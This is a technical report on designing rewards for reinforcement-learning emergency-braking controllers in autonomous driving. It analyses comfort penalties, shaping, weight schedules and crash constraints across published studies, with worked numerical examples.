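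Dubey, Agrawal and Kasad (2020), in *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System*, addressed over-braking by penalising a stop made too far from the obstacle. Their policy controlled both throttle and brakes. In their first scenario, a stationary object stood 60 metres ahead, and an early stop ended the drive and lost

0.01 × distance² + 15 points.

A car that stopped almost immediately, 55 metres short, would lose 45 points, nearly as many as the roughly 51 it would lose for hitting the object at 30 km/h. The car earned 0.5 points for every step without a crash or an early stop.

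Together these terms penalise stopping but reward crawling. A car that covers the 55 metres up to the safety limit at 1 metre per second collects the bonus for 55 seconds, or about 50 points after discounting at 0.99 per step. At 30 km/h it would collect about 24. A time limit would reduce the difference, but the 7.5-second limit Dubey and colleagues describe applies to their second scenario, where another car ignores the rules at an intersection.

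They also moved Chae and colleagues' braking penalty into the collision case, where it no longer discourages early braking and instead slightly penalizes having the brakes on at the moment of impact. The reported results are learning curves over 2,000 episodes and one successful drive through the intersection. They include no crash rate or count of early stops, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the early-stopping penalty works.

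### Charging for delay and for risk to the car behind

Delay is a natural measure of over-braking, since a car that brakes needlessly arrives later. *Navigating Potholes* (Wang, Piersall and colleagues, 2026) penalises the square of the relative delay. A manoeuvre that takes twice the reference time loses 1 point, and one that takes 10% longer loses 0.01. This discourages stopping and crawling but barely penalises brief false activations. On a 60-second drive, a needless brake that adds one second would lose less than 0.0003 points.

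Their planner chooses a target speed and a sideways position within the lane when it detects a pothole. Its reward also has a penalty for putting the following car at risk, calculated from the inverse of that car's TTC:

rear penalty = 10 × the sum over the manoeuvre of max(0, 1/TTC − 0.33)².

The penalty starts when the time to collision (TTC) with the vehicle behind falls below 3 seconds, and it rises steeply as TTC falls further. Unlike an ordinary comfort term, it accounts for the danger of braking in front of a tailgater when the same braking would be harmless on an empty road.

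Wang and colleagues tested the planner in 120 simulated cases where the car could not steer around the pothole. The driver behind kept a short gap and took 0.8 to 1.2 seconds to react. The car behind hit the planner's car in two cases (1.7%), compared with 16 (13.3%) for each of three methods that slowed down more. However, the planner kept the impact on the wheel within the safe limit less often, in 46.7% of cases compared with 54.2% for the others.

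The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it can't be attributed to the rear penalty alone. The delay penalty also discourages heavy braking, and the researchers did not train the planner without either term. The 13.3% figure does show how risky braking can be in close traffic. If a rear-end crash counts the same as the crash avoided, braking in those conditions is worthwhile only when the chance of a crash ahead exceeds roughly 13%.

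Copying these weights into a safety controller would be unsafe. At a TTC of 1 second, the rear penalty is about 4.5 points per sample. If the penalty is summed over every 0.02-second step of the traffic simulation, one second at that TTC loses more than 220 points. With C = 100, the controller would score higher by hitting a pedestrian than by braking in front of a tailgater. It could also reduce the rear penalty by speeding up, if it can accelerate. Multiplying the estimated probability of a rear-end crash by the penalty for that crash would keep both dangers on the same scale.

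### What passengers find comfortable

Without limits or penalties, training can produce manoeuvres that no passenger would accept. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost et al., 2026) describes policies that avoid collisions by braking and steering at the last second, in a simulator that allows a switch from full braking to full throttle within 0.1 seconds. To penalise such driving, a designer needs to know at what point it becomes uncomfortable.

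Published limits on jerk differ by up to a factor of eleven. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets the limit at 0.9 metres per second cubed, and *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving* sets it at 1. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) treats up to 1 as comfortable and up to 2 as acceptable. *Open-Source Tool Based Framework for Automated Performance Evaluation of an AD Function* (2024) uses 5 as its reference value. *Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller* (2023) accepts 10 for an industrial product and calls it comfortable. Most of these figures come from earlier literature, not from new tests with passengers.

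The limits in ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, fall in the middle. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) reports that the standard lets braking build up at an average of no more than 2.5 metres per second cubed at speeds above 20 metres per second, and no more than 5 metres per second cubed at speeds below 5 metres per second.

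Limits on deceleration agree more closely than limits on jerk. *Impact analysis of cooperative perception* uses 2 metres per second squared, while the open-source framework and the industrial cruise controller both use 3.5. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) reports that the ISO 15622 limit falls from 5 to 3.5 as speed rises. A designer can therefore assume with some confidence that braking above about 3.5 is uncomfortable, but has no comparable figure for jerk.

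Some of the disagreement over jerk probably comes from how it is measured. If braking rises from 0 to 3 metres per second squared in 0.3 seconds, the jerk averages 10 metres per second cubed over those 0.3 seconds but 3 over a full second. The same stop can therefore meet one published limit and exceed another.

Comfort also depends on who is on board. Rothenhäusler and colleagues adopt comfort profiles from earlier work, which range from public transport, where standing passengers can lose their balance, through seated car occupants to the extremes of observed human driving. *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) found that older participants reported more comfort than younger ones at similar levels of braking. On average, participants' heart rates rose during a stop by about 1.2 beats per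 minute more for each extra metre per second squared of peak braking.

Passenger studies support penalising both acceleration and jerk. *Research on the Comfort of Vehicle Passengers Considering the Vehicle Motion State* found that comfort during acceleration was related to acceleration, jerk and the passenger's susceptibility to motion sickness. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* reports that De Winkel and colleagues found a strong linear relation between jerk and perceived ride quality. Neither finding gives a single limit that suits everyone.

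nuPlan, a planning benchmark, takes its limits from recorded human driving. It checks six signals, including lengthwise acceleration and jerk. Another benchmark, Bench2Drive, reused the limits with several errors that *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) identifies. A mismatch in sampling rate doubled every jerk value, and the code compared yaw (turning) rates in degrees with limits in radians, which inflates them about 57 times. Anyone who copies a published limit into a reward also has to copy its units, sampling rate and smoothing.

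Even a correctly calculated comfort score can reward the wrong behaviour. Bench2Drive's comfort score is the share of moments at which every signal is within its limits. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a stalled car gets a perfect score. The limits also come from ordinary driving, but the benchmark consists of unusual hazards that often call for hard braking. A car that responds correctly is therefore marked as uncomfortable. A safety controller faces similar hazards, so a comfort term based on ordinary driving would penalise the controller for the stops it is meant to make.

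### When comfort outweighs a crash

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead. The controller can brake at 8 metres per second squared, brake at 3, or do nothing. The reward subtracts C = 100 for a crash and w times the square of the deceleration for each second of braking.

At 8, the car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. This takes 2.5 seconds, so the comfort cost is w × 64 × 2.5 = 160w. At 3, the car would need 67 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle after 2.45 seconds at 12.6 metres per second. It loses w × 9 × 2.45, or about 22w, plus 100 for the crash. The emergency stop scores higher when

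160w < 100 + 22w,

so w must be below about 0.72. The limit is tighter if the controller can also choose No-Op, which loses 100 points for the crash and nothing for comfort. The emergency stop then wins only when 160w < 100, or w < 0.625.

| Comfort weight w | Brake at 8 (stops) | Brake at 3 (crashes) | No-Op (crashes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −16 | −102 | −100 |
| 0.7 | −112 | −115 | −100 |
| 1 | −160 | −122 | −100 |

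With w = 0.7, the emergency stop scores higher than gentle braking, but driving into the obstacle without braking scores highest. Discounting slightly worsens the problem because the discomfort starts immediately and the crash comes two seconds later. At γ = 0.99 per 0.1-second step, the limit on w drops from 0.625 to about 0.58.

These limits assume that the crash is certain. When it is not, the k / C rule applies, with the discomfort penalty for the stop acting as an intervention penalty of k = 160w. With w = 0.1, the controller makes the emergency stop only if the chance of a crash is above 16%. For it to stop at 5%, w has to be below about 0.03. A weight that looks harmless in a test with a solid obstacle can therefore suppress braking when the sensor readings are less certain. The designer should add any separate intervention penalty to 160w before checking the ratio.

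A jerk limit can cause the same kind of crash. If braking builds up at 2.5 metres per second cubed, the high-speed figure in ISO 15622, the car reaches the obstacle after about 2.2 seconds, still travelling at 14 metres per second. ISO (2018) intended the standard for systems that follow traffic on highways and does not require them to react to stationary objects.

Real cars show a similar conflict. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined the open-source driving software Openpilot and data from three cars with adaptive cruise control: a Tesla, a Honda and a Toyota. In all of them, the maximum braking appeared to fall as speed rose. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the manufacturers did this for comfort, and warn that the limited braking can leave dangerously small gaps or cause crashes.

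### Switching comfort off in an emergency

One solution is to penalize discomfort only when there is no real danger. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, already makes this distinction. It requires a car to restore its following distance without harsh braking unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary, according to the text published by Lexploria. A collision risk counts as imminent if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not avoid the crash, as quoted in WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features*.

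Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025) built a reward with a similar switch in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*. They wanted to train a controller from recorded drives, which contain no rewards, so they calculated a reward for every camera image. A danger flag depends on whether a pedestrian is in the road, whether vehicles hide a crossing and whether a pedestrian has just disappeared from view. The car earns points for speed unless the flag is on, in which case it loses points for driving fast near a pedestrian and for hitting one.

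The switch replaces the reward for progress but keeps the smoothness penalty, which is based on squared acceleration. The calculation above therefore still applies in an emergency, and the penalty's weight has to be small. A stationary car incurs no penalty while the flag is on, so the reward gives it no incentive to move until the flag clears.

Asodia and colleagues trained policies on these rewards with three algorithms and tested each in 100 simulated drives per setting. The hardest setting had 50 pedestrians and a van that hid the crossing.

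| Training algorithm | Reached the goal | Collision | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 91% | 3% | 6% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| Behavioral proximal policy optimization | 91% | 9% | 0% |

All three algorithms learned from the same rewards, but the share of drives that ran out of time ranged from 0% to 58%. Conservative Q-learning is designed to lower its estimates for actions that are rare in the data, which may explain much of its hesitation. The reward alone does not explain its 58 stalled drives, because the other two algorithms rarely stalled.

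The flag is less reliable than the label "human-aligned" suggests. In 1,315 images of real driving, one person marked 318 as unsafe. The method flagged only 28.9% of those, along with 235 (23.6%) of the 997 images the person considered safe. Asodia and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because it rests on a single annotator, who missed at least one pedestrian that the method found. Still, a flag this noisy would often change the controller's incentives at the wrong moment.

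An accurate switch creates a different loophole, because the controller can create the danger that turns off the comfort penalty. Suppose the penalty stops when the TTC falls below 2 seconds. A car at 20 metres per second detects a stationary obstacle 80 metres away. Braking at once at 2.5 metres per second squared takes 8 seconds and incurs a penalty of 50w. If the car waits until the gap is just under 40 metres, it can brake at slightly over 5 metres per second squared with no comfort penalty. Once the penalty is off, the car also has no reason to choose moderate braking over full braking. Regulation 157's threshold of 5 metres per second squared would have the same weakness as a reward switch, since a driver can turn any hazard into an emergency by waiting long enough to brake.

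A penalty for breaching the same 2-second limit would discourage the delay. At 1 point per 0.1-second step, the late stop would lose about 40 points. The reward could also penalize only braking harder than was needed when the hazard first became detectable, a moment that a simulator can record. The deceleration needed at that moment is speed² / (2 × gap).

For the obstacle first visible at 80 metres, the allowance stays at 2.5 however long the car waits. A prompt stop incurs no penalty, and the late stop at 5 loses w × 2.5² × 4 = 25w. For the obstacle that appears at 40 metres, the allowance is 5, so the emergency stop at 8 loses w × 3² × 2.5 = 22.5w instead of 160w. The comfort weight could then be as high as 4.4 before No-Op scored better than the emergency stop when No-Op was certain to crash. Braking within the allowance incurs no penalty, so this reward still needs an intervention penalty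 to keep the controller from braking for hazards that the driving system was already handling.

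## Adding guidance terms without changing which behaviour is best

Because crashes are rare, designers often add guidance terms to the reward, as in most of the papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed. These terms reward behaviour that usually leads to good outcomes, such as keeping a wide gap or staying near the middle of the lane. To tell guidance from an outcome, a designer can ask whether anyone would care about the event if it had no further consequences. By that test, a collision penalty measures an outcome and a bonus for a wide gap is guidance.

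A controller may maximise a guidance term at the expense of the intended outcome. If it receives a reward at every time step for a wide gap to the vehicle ahead, it will brake to widen the gap even when there is no hazard.

### Rewarding changes instead of states

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a form of guidance that avoids this problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. The reward at each step then gains

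shaping term = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Whatever Φ is, the best policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added term can change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the problem. (Rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor is also safe.) The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

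The proof is short. Write Φ₀ for the potential at the start of a drive and Φₙ for the potential at its end, after n steps. The discounted shaping terms add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + (γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁) + … + (γⁿΦₙ − γⁿ⁻¹Φₙ₋₁) = γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀.

Every potential between Φ₀ and Φₙ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Φ₀ is fixed before the controller acts, so it lowers the return of every policy equally. Only γⁿΦₙ depends on what the controller does, and it is zero if the designer sets Φ to zero wherever a drive ends.

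Shaping can change which behaviour is best if the potential is not zero when an episode ends. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives the example of an agent that can finish in a state worth 0 points with a potential of 1,000, or in one worth 100 points with a potential of 10. With shaping, the final step earns 1,000γ or 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless state whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ points out that the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts off a drive, which designers can easily overlook because nothing special happens at that moment.

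### A safety margin as the potential

Suppose Φ is the gap to the car ahead in metres divided by 10, with the gap capped at 40 metres. A 20-metre gap then has a potential of 2, and a 40-metre gap has a potential of 4. The table compares three ways of driving for 60 seconds (600 steps), starting with a 20-metre gap. It leaves out discounting and the time needed to change the gap.

| Behaviour | Bonus of Φ at every step | Bonus only when the gap widens | Shaping term |
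|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 20 m | 1,200 | 0 | −2 |
| Widen to 40 m and stay there | 2,400 | 2 | −2 |
| Widen to 40 m and close up again, ten times | about 1,800 | 20 | −2 |

With the plain bonus, hanging back earns 1,200 extra points, and a longer drive would earn more. Dividing the bonus by 100 still leaves 12 points, far more than the 2 points that a two-second intervention loses at 0.1 per step. The controller can collect the bonus for widening the gap repeatedly by braking and then letting the gap close. Grześ describes the same problem in early work, where agents kept returning to a rewarded area because they lost no points by leaving it. The shaping term also rewards the car for widening the gap, but subtracts those points when the gap closes or the drive ends. Braking for a larger margin therefore earns no net points, and the intervention penalty makes No-Op the better choice.

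With discounting, the car gradually loses the points it gained by widening the gap. At γ = 0.99, it loses 0.04 points per step while keeping a 40-metre gap and 0.02 while keeping a 20-metre gap. Over an endless drive, the difference exactly offsets the gain from widening. If a programmer leaves γ out of the shaping term but trains with a discount of 0.99, the car keeps the nearly 2 points it gains by widening the gap, which is enough to cancel the intervention penalty.

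The value of Φ at the end of the drive also matters. If Φ keeps its value at the 60-second limit, a controller that brakes just beforehand finishes with 4 points instead of 2. If Φ is instead −5 times the risk, and the risk is 1 just before a crash, setting Φ to zero at the crash adds 5 points in that step. These points only return what the shaping term subtracted as the risk rose, though they can look like a reward for crashing. Removing them would in effect raise the collision penalty by about 5 points.

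The potential can use information that the controller never receives, such as exact positions from the simulator. Even iPrism's escape-route measure, which is slow to compute, could be used as the potential. This would have removed the exploit in which Jha and colleagues' controller kept the car still to collect points for low risk. But the 2024 iPrism reward has no collision term, so anyone who turned its risk term into a potential would have to add a collision penalty.

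### What shaping can and cannot repair

A good potential gives the controller earlier feedback on the consequences of an action. The ideal Φ is the best return achievable from each state. In the two-car example, braking at twenty metres then earns a shaped reward of 0, while No-Op earns about −74. The controller receives that penalty as soon as it chooses No-Op, two steps before the crash. Nobody knows the ideal potential before training, but a rough guess can provide part of the benefit.

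In the basic form of Q-learning, adding the shaping term has the same effect as starting the estimates of future return at Φ. A good starting guess speeds up learning, but experience eventually overrides it, so shaping cannot repair a reward that doesn't penalise braking. Over the 1,000 approaches, the reward for collisions and breaches totals 0 for braking throughout, 0 for braking only in danger and −170 for No-Op. If every approach starts with a potential of 2, shaping changes these totals to −2,000, −2,000 and −2,170. The two braking policies still tie, and uncertainty still breaks the tie in favour of braking, so the controller may just learn to over-brake faster.

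If over-braking disappears after the designer adds a correct shaping term, the original reward was probably sound and training had got stuck.

It is less certain how much learning time shaping saves in driving. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running robot, notes that reports of faster learning come mostly from grid worlds and other small problems. Most successes in robotics have used direct guidance terms, without the guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same.

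### Raising the collision weight during training

For policies that get stuck parked, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low collision weight and raising it to its true value during training. The shaping theorem does not cover this, even in its later extension to potentials that change over time, because changing the weight changes the penalty for a collision itself. Each stage of training therefore has its own best policy, and the method is sound only if the controller has enough time to learn under the final weights.

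Suppose C rises steadily from 10 to 100 during training while the intervention cost k stays at 1 per approach. At C = 100, braking is worthwhile in the 50 riskiest approaches, where the chance of a crash is 1.8%. If training stops halfway, at C = 55, braking in those approaches saves 0.018 × 55 = 0.99 points and loses 1, so the best policy is never to brake. If training instead starts with a low k and raises it, stopping early leaves a controller that brakes too often.

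The final stage can also fail even when training runs to the end. Many training schedules shrink each update towards zero, so a weight that reaches its true value only at the last step has almost no effect. Q-learning often reuses stored experience, and the stored rewards may have been calculated with the old weights.

In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) used such a schedule to train simulated highway traffic. The reward for progress fades to zero while the collision weight rises from 1 to 2.69, and the traffic becomes denser late in training. On 512 recorded highway scenes, 96.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 83.9% for a version without the schedules. That version left out both the reward and traffic changes, so the comparison can't show how much the collision weight contributed. Qiu and colleagues warn that standard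 training can overshoot when the weights shift, and they used a more cautious algorithm to reduce late collapses. The final collision weight is also lenient, since a crash loses less than the 3.3 points that a well-executed arrival earns.

Saleem and Kim (2026), in *CORAL*, tested two schedules separately in training a policy to drive whole routes. Over five stages, one schedule lengthens the routes and the other shifts the weights from progress towards smoothness and traffic rules. With both schedules, the policy reached the goal in all 20 test drives. Removing either one lowered the success rate, and removing both cut it to 55%. This is better evidence for scheduling weights in general than for raising a collision weight, because the collision penalty is not one of the weighted terms. The policy also drove just as well without its obstacle sensor, which suggests the test required little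 braking for other road users.

### The risk-aware shaping study of 2023

In *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added guidance to the reward for a simulated racing car without using the guarantee, which was then 24 years old. They raised the penalty for risky driving, such as getting close to the edge of the track, from 1 to 200 points and the bonus for reaching new track from 1 to 1.4. The penalties of 600 points for a collision and 1 point for each time step did not change.

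Neither change meets the condition, so both can change which policy is best. A car that moves away from the edge does not get its 200 points back. The bonus depends on where the car has already been, which a potential based on the current state cannot express. Changing the best policy may be acceptable if the designer wants to penalise leaving the track, but the weight then needs the same justification as a collision penalty.

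Wu and colleagues trained three algorithms and tested each for 1,000 drives. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that changes the policy in small steps, the car left the track 5 times instead of 721. The researchers had also lengthened the training drives from 700 to 1,200 steps, so the improvement may not come from the risk penalty alone. The PPO car also braked much more often and drove more slowly than the car trained with one of the other algorithms, and the researchers suggest adding further terms to discourage this.

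The Q-learning car never left the track and came near the edge least often because it took no action at any step. The reward helps explain why it stayed still. A drive ended once the total reward fell to −400, so a stationary car lost about 400 points, the same as a moving car that incurred the risk penalty twice. Moving therefore offered little advantage to a policy that could not yet steer.

### The case for fewer terms

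Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, would remove most guidance terms, arguing that rewards with many added terms create loopholes and leave training stuck in poor policies. Their main example is the reward from Roach, an earlier driving policy. This reward gives points at each step for matching the speed, position and direction chosen by a set of rules. At a red light the rules set the speed to zero, so a waiting car collects points without any risk of a crash. Some policies learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Even fully trained policies sometimes slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as they approached a green light.

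Their own reward has one source of points:

reward = percentage of the route completed in this step × penalty factors − terminal penalty.

The factors lie between 0 and 1 and fall when the car speeds, strays from its lane, drives uncomfortably or gets too close to a collision. A crash ends the drive and subtracts 1 point. A route contains only 100 points, so the car cannot earn more by waiting.

Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on both rewards with PPO. They varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps each update averages over, because larger mini-batches make it easier to train on many computers at once. The score combines route completion with deductions for infractions, and the table gives the mean and spread over five training runs.

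| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, with many guidance terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At the larger size, the Roach policy got stuck standing still on many routes, because a stationary car still earned points for position and direction. The drop from 34 to 2 is convincing, but the two rewards' best results are close. With 30 times as much data and a wider view of the road, CaRL later reached 64, compared with 73 for a rule-based planner that had extra information about each test scenario.

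The result is evidence against guidance like Roach's, but not against potentials. A potential for the right speed would not have rewarded the car for waiting at a green light, because it rewards only changes in the potential. A reward with few terms is not always enough, either. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* uses only three terms, for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. When Qiu and colleagues retrained that method on highways, it succeeded in 26.6% of attempts, or 43.7% with their own network. However, their full method differed in more than the reward.

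A short reward can still have the wrong weights. CaRL's reward gives 50 − 1 = 49 points to a car that crashes halfway and 0 to a parked car, so the reward fails the preference test. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the terminal penalty small so that an unskilled policy does not lose points for starting to drive.

This would make a safety controller brake late. On a 1 km route driven at 10 metres per second, with ten steps per second and their discount factor of 0.99, the discounted future reward is about 10 points. A crash therefore loses about 11 points, while a one-second delay loses about 0.96. The controller would accept that delay only if it cut the chance of a crash by more than 9 percentage points.

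### Adding terms or multiplying them

CaRL also multiplies its terms, unlike most driving rewards. Jaeger and colleagues tried an additive version for the nuPlan benchmark, with route completion, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort weighted 5:5:4:2. A stationary car can earn 11/16 of the maximum additive reward, because it can get full marks for everything except route completion, but it earns nothing when the terms are multiplied. Jha and colleagues likewise multiplied their low-risk term by a speed factor.

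The additive reward did better on nuPlan, scoring 93.1 compared with 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car, although that policy also trained on twice as much data. It did worse in CARLA because policies got stuck not driving. The nuPlan drives start at the recorded human driver's speed, so a policy there can't begin by standing still.

A reward from October 2026 combines the two forms. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, trained a driving policy from recorded drives, scoring 3.2 seconds at a time:

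reward per step = progress × six factors − penalties for nearly leaving the road or nearly colliding.

The comfort factor cannot fall below 0.5, and the other five cannot fall below 0.1. A collision replaces the score for the whole 3.2 seconds with −5. The minimums keep some reward for progress even when the driving is poor. Without them, a policy that breaks every comfort limit early in training would earn nothing, and training would have no reward signal to improve it. Selim and colleagues also count backward progress as zero, since multiplying a negative number by a small factor would raise the score for bad driving.

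The comfort factor's floor of 0.5 also keeps emergency braking more rewarding than a collision. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with an obstacle 40 metres ahead, and full speed earns 1 point per step. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 25 steps at half speed on average, which earns 12.5 points, or 6.25 at the lowest comfort factor, ignoring discounting and the other terms. Hitting the obstacle scores −5. Discomfort alone therefore can't make driving into the obstacle the best choice, whereas the additive comfort penalty considered earlier did so at a weight of 0.7. On an empty road, the same stop would still lose about 19 of the 25 points available, so the reward also discourages needless braking.

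That protection weakens if the discomfort penalty lasts longer than the stop. In CARLA, CaRL's comfort factor also has a floor of 0.5, but it stays reduced for 500 simulator steps, or 50 seconds. On the 1 km route, a stop that broke all six comfort limits would reduce later reward by about 5 points, almost half the loss from a crash. This should seldom happen with CaRL's very loose limits in CARLA, but it could with limits taken from ordinary driving.

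A multiplicative penalty also has no effect when progress is zero. Suppose a designer penalizes interventions by multiplying progress by 0.9 whenever the controller acts. While the driving system waits at a red light, the controller can hold the brakes without being penalized. A safety controller's intervention penalty should therefore be subtracted, even if the comfort term is multiplied.

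## Using constraints and limits on the controller's authority

The ratio C / k depends on how many needless interventions are as bad as one crash, and any such number is hard to defend. Naming an acceptable crash rate is often easier. With a *constraint*, the designer sets that rate as a limit, and training determines the penalty for an intervention.

### Setting a crash limit

The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It has the states, actions and reward of ordinary reinforcement learning, plus a separate cost and a limit on the expected total of that cost. For a safety controller, let N be the expected number of interventions per 1,000 approaches and X the expected number of crashes. The problem is then to

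minimise N subject to X ≤ d,

where d is the highest crash rate the designer will accept.

Training algorithms need a single score, so they combine the two quantities in a formula called the *Lagrangian*:

L = N + λ(X − d).

The *multiplier* λ is never negative. The controller minimizes L, while a second process adjusts λ to maximize it. If X is above d, raising λ increases L without limit, so the controller can keep L down only by reducing crashes. If X is at or below d, L is largest at λ = 0, where it equals N. The best policy is therefore the one with the fewest interventions among those that meet the limit, which solves the original problem.

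While λ stays fixed, the term λd is a constant, and the controller simply minimises N + λX. This is the earlier reward with k = 1 and C = λ. The multiplier is therefore the price ratio C / k, and training finds it by repeated correction:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (X − d)),

where η sets the size of each step.

The 1,000 approaches have the same crash risks as before, 1.8% in each of the riskiest 50 and about 0.0105% in each of the rest. Braking in a risky approach is worthwhile when 0.018 × λ is more than 1, which means λ must be above 55.6. The table shows three updates with d = 0.2, η = 50 and a starting value of λ = 30.

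| Update | λ before | Controller's best policy | X | X − d | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Never brake | 1.0 | +0.8 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | Brake in the riskiest 50 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 65 |
| 3 | 65 | Brake in the riskiest 50 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 60 |

The fourth update lowers λ to 55. The controller then stops braking, crashes rise, and λ jumps to 95. From there the cycle repeats, with the controller braking for eight updates and not braking for one. The crash rate averages exactly 0.2 over each cycle, but an engineer who stops training during the update without braking gets a controller that never brakes.

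*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) avoids this by keeping all the policies from training and picking one at random for each drive. The paper proves that, when such mixtures are allowed, every limit corresponds to some penalty weight with the same optimal solutions, and vice versa. The proof requires that some policy stays strictly within the limit and that the limit changes which policy is best. A constraint therefore can't produce better behaviour than a well-chosen C / k, and its only advantage is that the designer doesn't have to search for the ratio.

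Nobody would want a safety controller that never brakes on one drive in nine, even if its average is acceptable. It is better here to keep the policy that brakes in the riskiest 50, even though it does better than the limit requires.

### Capping interventions instead

A designer can also reverse the problem and minimise crashes subject to a cap on interventions. With a cap of 20 per 1,000 approaches, the controller brakes in 20 of the 50 risky ones and X is 0.64. With a cap of 50, X is 0.1. With a cap of 200, the controller also brakes in 150 ordinary approaches, which lowers X only to 0.084. Every intervention reduces risk a little, so the controller always uses the full cap, and a high cap leads to over-braking again.

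The cap's advantage is that interventions are easy to count. A few thousand approaches are enough for a usable estimate of the intervention rate, but not of the crash rate. A cap therefore suits early development, or a product with a firm limit on how often it may interrupt a drive.

The weakness of an intervention cap is that it doesn't rise with the danger. If the training traffic contained 250 risky approaches instead of 50, a cap of 50 would leave 200 without braking, and X would be about 3.7. A crash limit of 0.2 would instead raise λ until the controller braked in nearly all 250. A crash limit is the better choice when the safety target is fixed and the simulator produces realistic crash rates. Training traffic is often much more dangerous than real traffic, so a designer who uses a cap has to set it for the training traffic and then check the intervention rate in ordinary driving.

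Either limit should apply only during training, because a controller on the road must still be able to brake after it has braked 50 times.

### A driver that relied on its guardian

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, capped interventions for a different reason. They trained a driving policy (the learner) in simulation with a guardian made up of an expert policy and a switch. The switch let the learner's action through if the expert was likely enough to take that action itself, and otherwise the expert took over. In this report's terms, the guardian is the safety controller and the learner is the driving system.

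The learner earned reward for progress whether it or the guardian was driving. Dangerous actions made the guardian take over, and the guardian's good driving added to the learner's return, so training favoured dangerous actions. Without a cap on takeovers, they became extremely frequent. When Peng and colleagues tested this learner alone, it drove straight at the edge of the road and never reached its destination. With a cap, the learner needed the guardian less as training went on. When it drove alone on new roads, it reached its destination in 85% of drives, compared with 86% for the expert.

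A multiplier enforced the cap, but its plain update made training unstable because it only adds up past errors, which produces swings like the cycle above. Two terms were added to the update, one for the size of the current error and one for how fast it is changing, as in an ordinary industrial controller. Without those terms, the success rate was 67%.

The same reliance could develop in a driving system that keeps learning after a safety controller is in place. A manufacturer that retrains its driving system in simulation with the controller switched on should penalise the system each time the controller intervenes, and also test it with the controller switched off.

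Some later work avoids the problem by adding protection only after training. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) puts a safety filter around a finished policy without retraining it, so the policy cannot adapt to the filter. People can also come to rely on a filter. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) had people drive a racing simulator unaided after ten minutes with a safety filter, partly to look for such reliance. They list reliance as a limitation of their filter and suggest adding cues that coach the driver before the filter has to act.

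### Bounds from a braking-distance rule

A constraint on averages shapes the policy during training but does not block individual actions while the car is driving. A hard limit does this by checking each action and replacing any that fails the check. Engineers often call a set of hand-written limits around a learned policy a *safety cage*.

De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, derive such limits from a braking rule:

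min(gap, gap + v²/2b − u²/2b) > safe gap.

Here v is the speed of the car ahead, u is the speed of the car behind, and b is the maximum deceleration of each car. The longer expression is the gap that would remain if both cars braked to a halt. The plain gap is also included because a fast car ahead has a long stopping distance, so even a tiny gap could pass without it.

The two-car example starts with speeds of 20 and 10 metres per second and a gap of 40 metres. With b = 5 and a safe gap of 2 metres (both chosen for illustration), the remaining gap is 40 + 10 − 40 = 10 metres, so the car passes the test. At a gap of 30 metres the result is 0 and the car fails. Rearranging the rule gives the highest permitted speed:

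u < √(v² + 2b × (gap − safe gap)).

At 30 metres the limit is √(100 + 280), or about 19.5 metres per second. If the policy's command is to stay at 20 metres per second, the cage reduces it to 19.5. At 20 metres the limit is 16.7.

The rule leaves out reaction time. Two cars travelling 3 metres apart at 20 metres per second satisfy it, although a delay of 0.28 seconds was enough to cause a crash in the earlier example. The safe gap must therefore include the distance covered before the brakes act, which is 10 metres at that speed for a delay of half a second.

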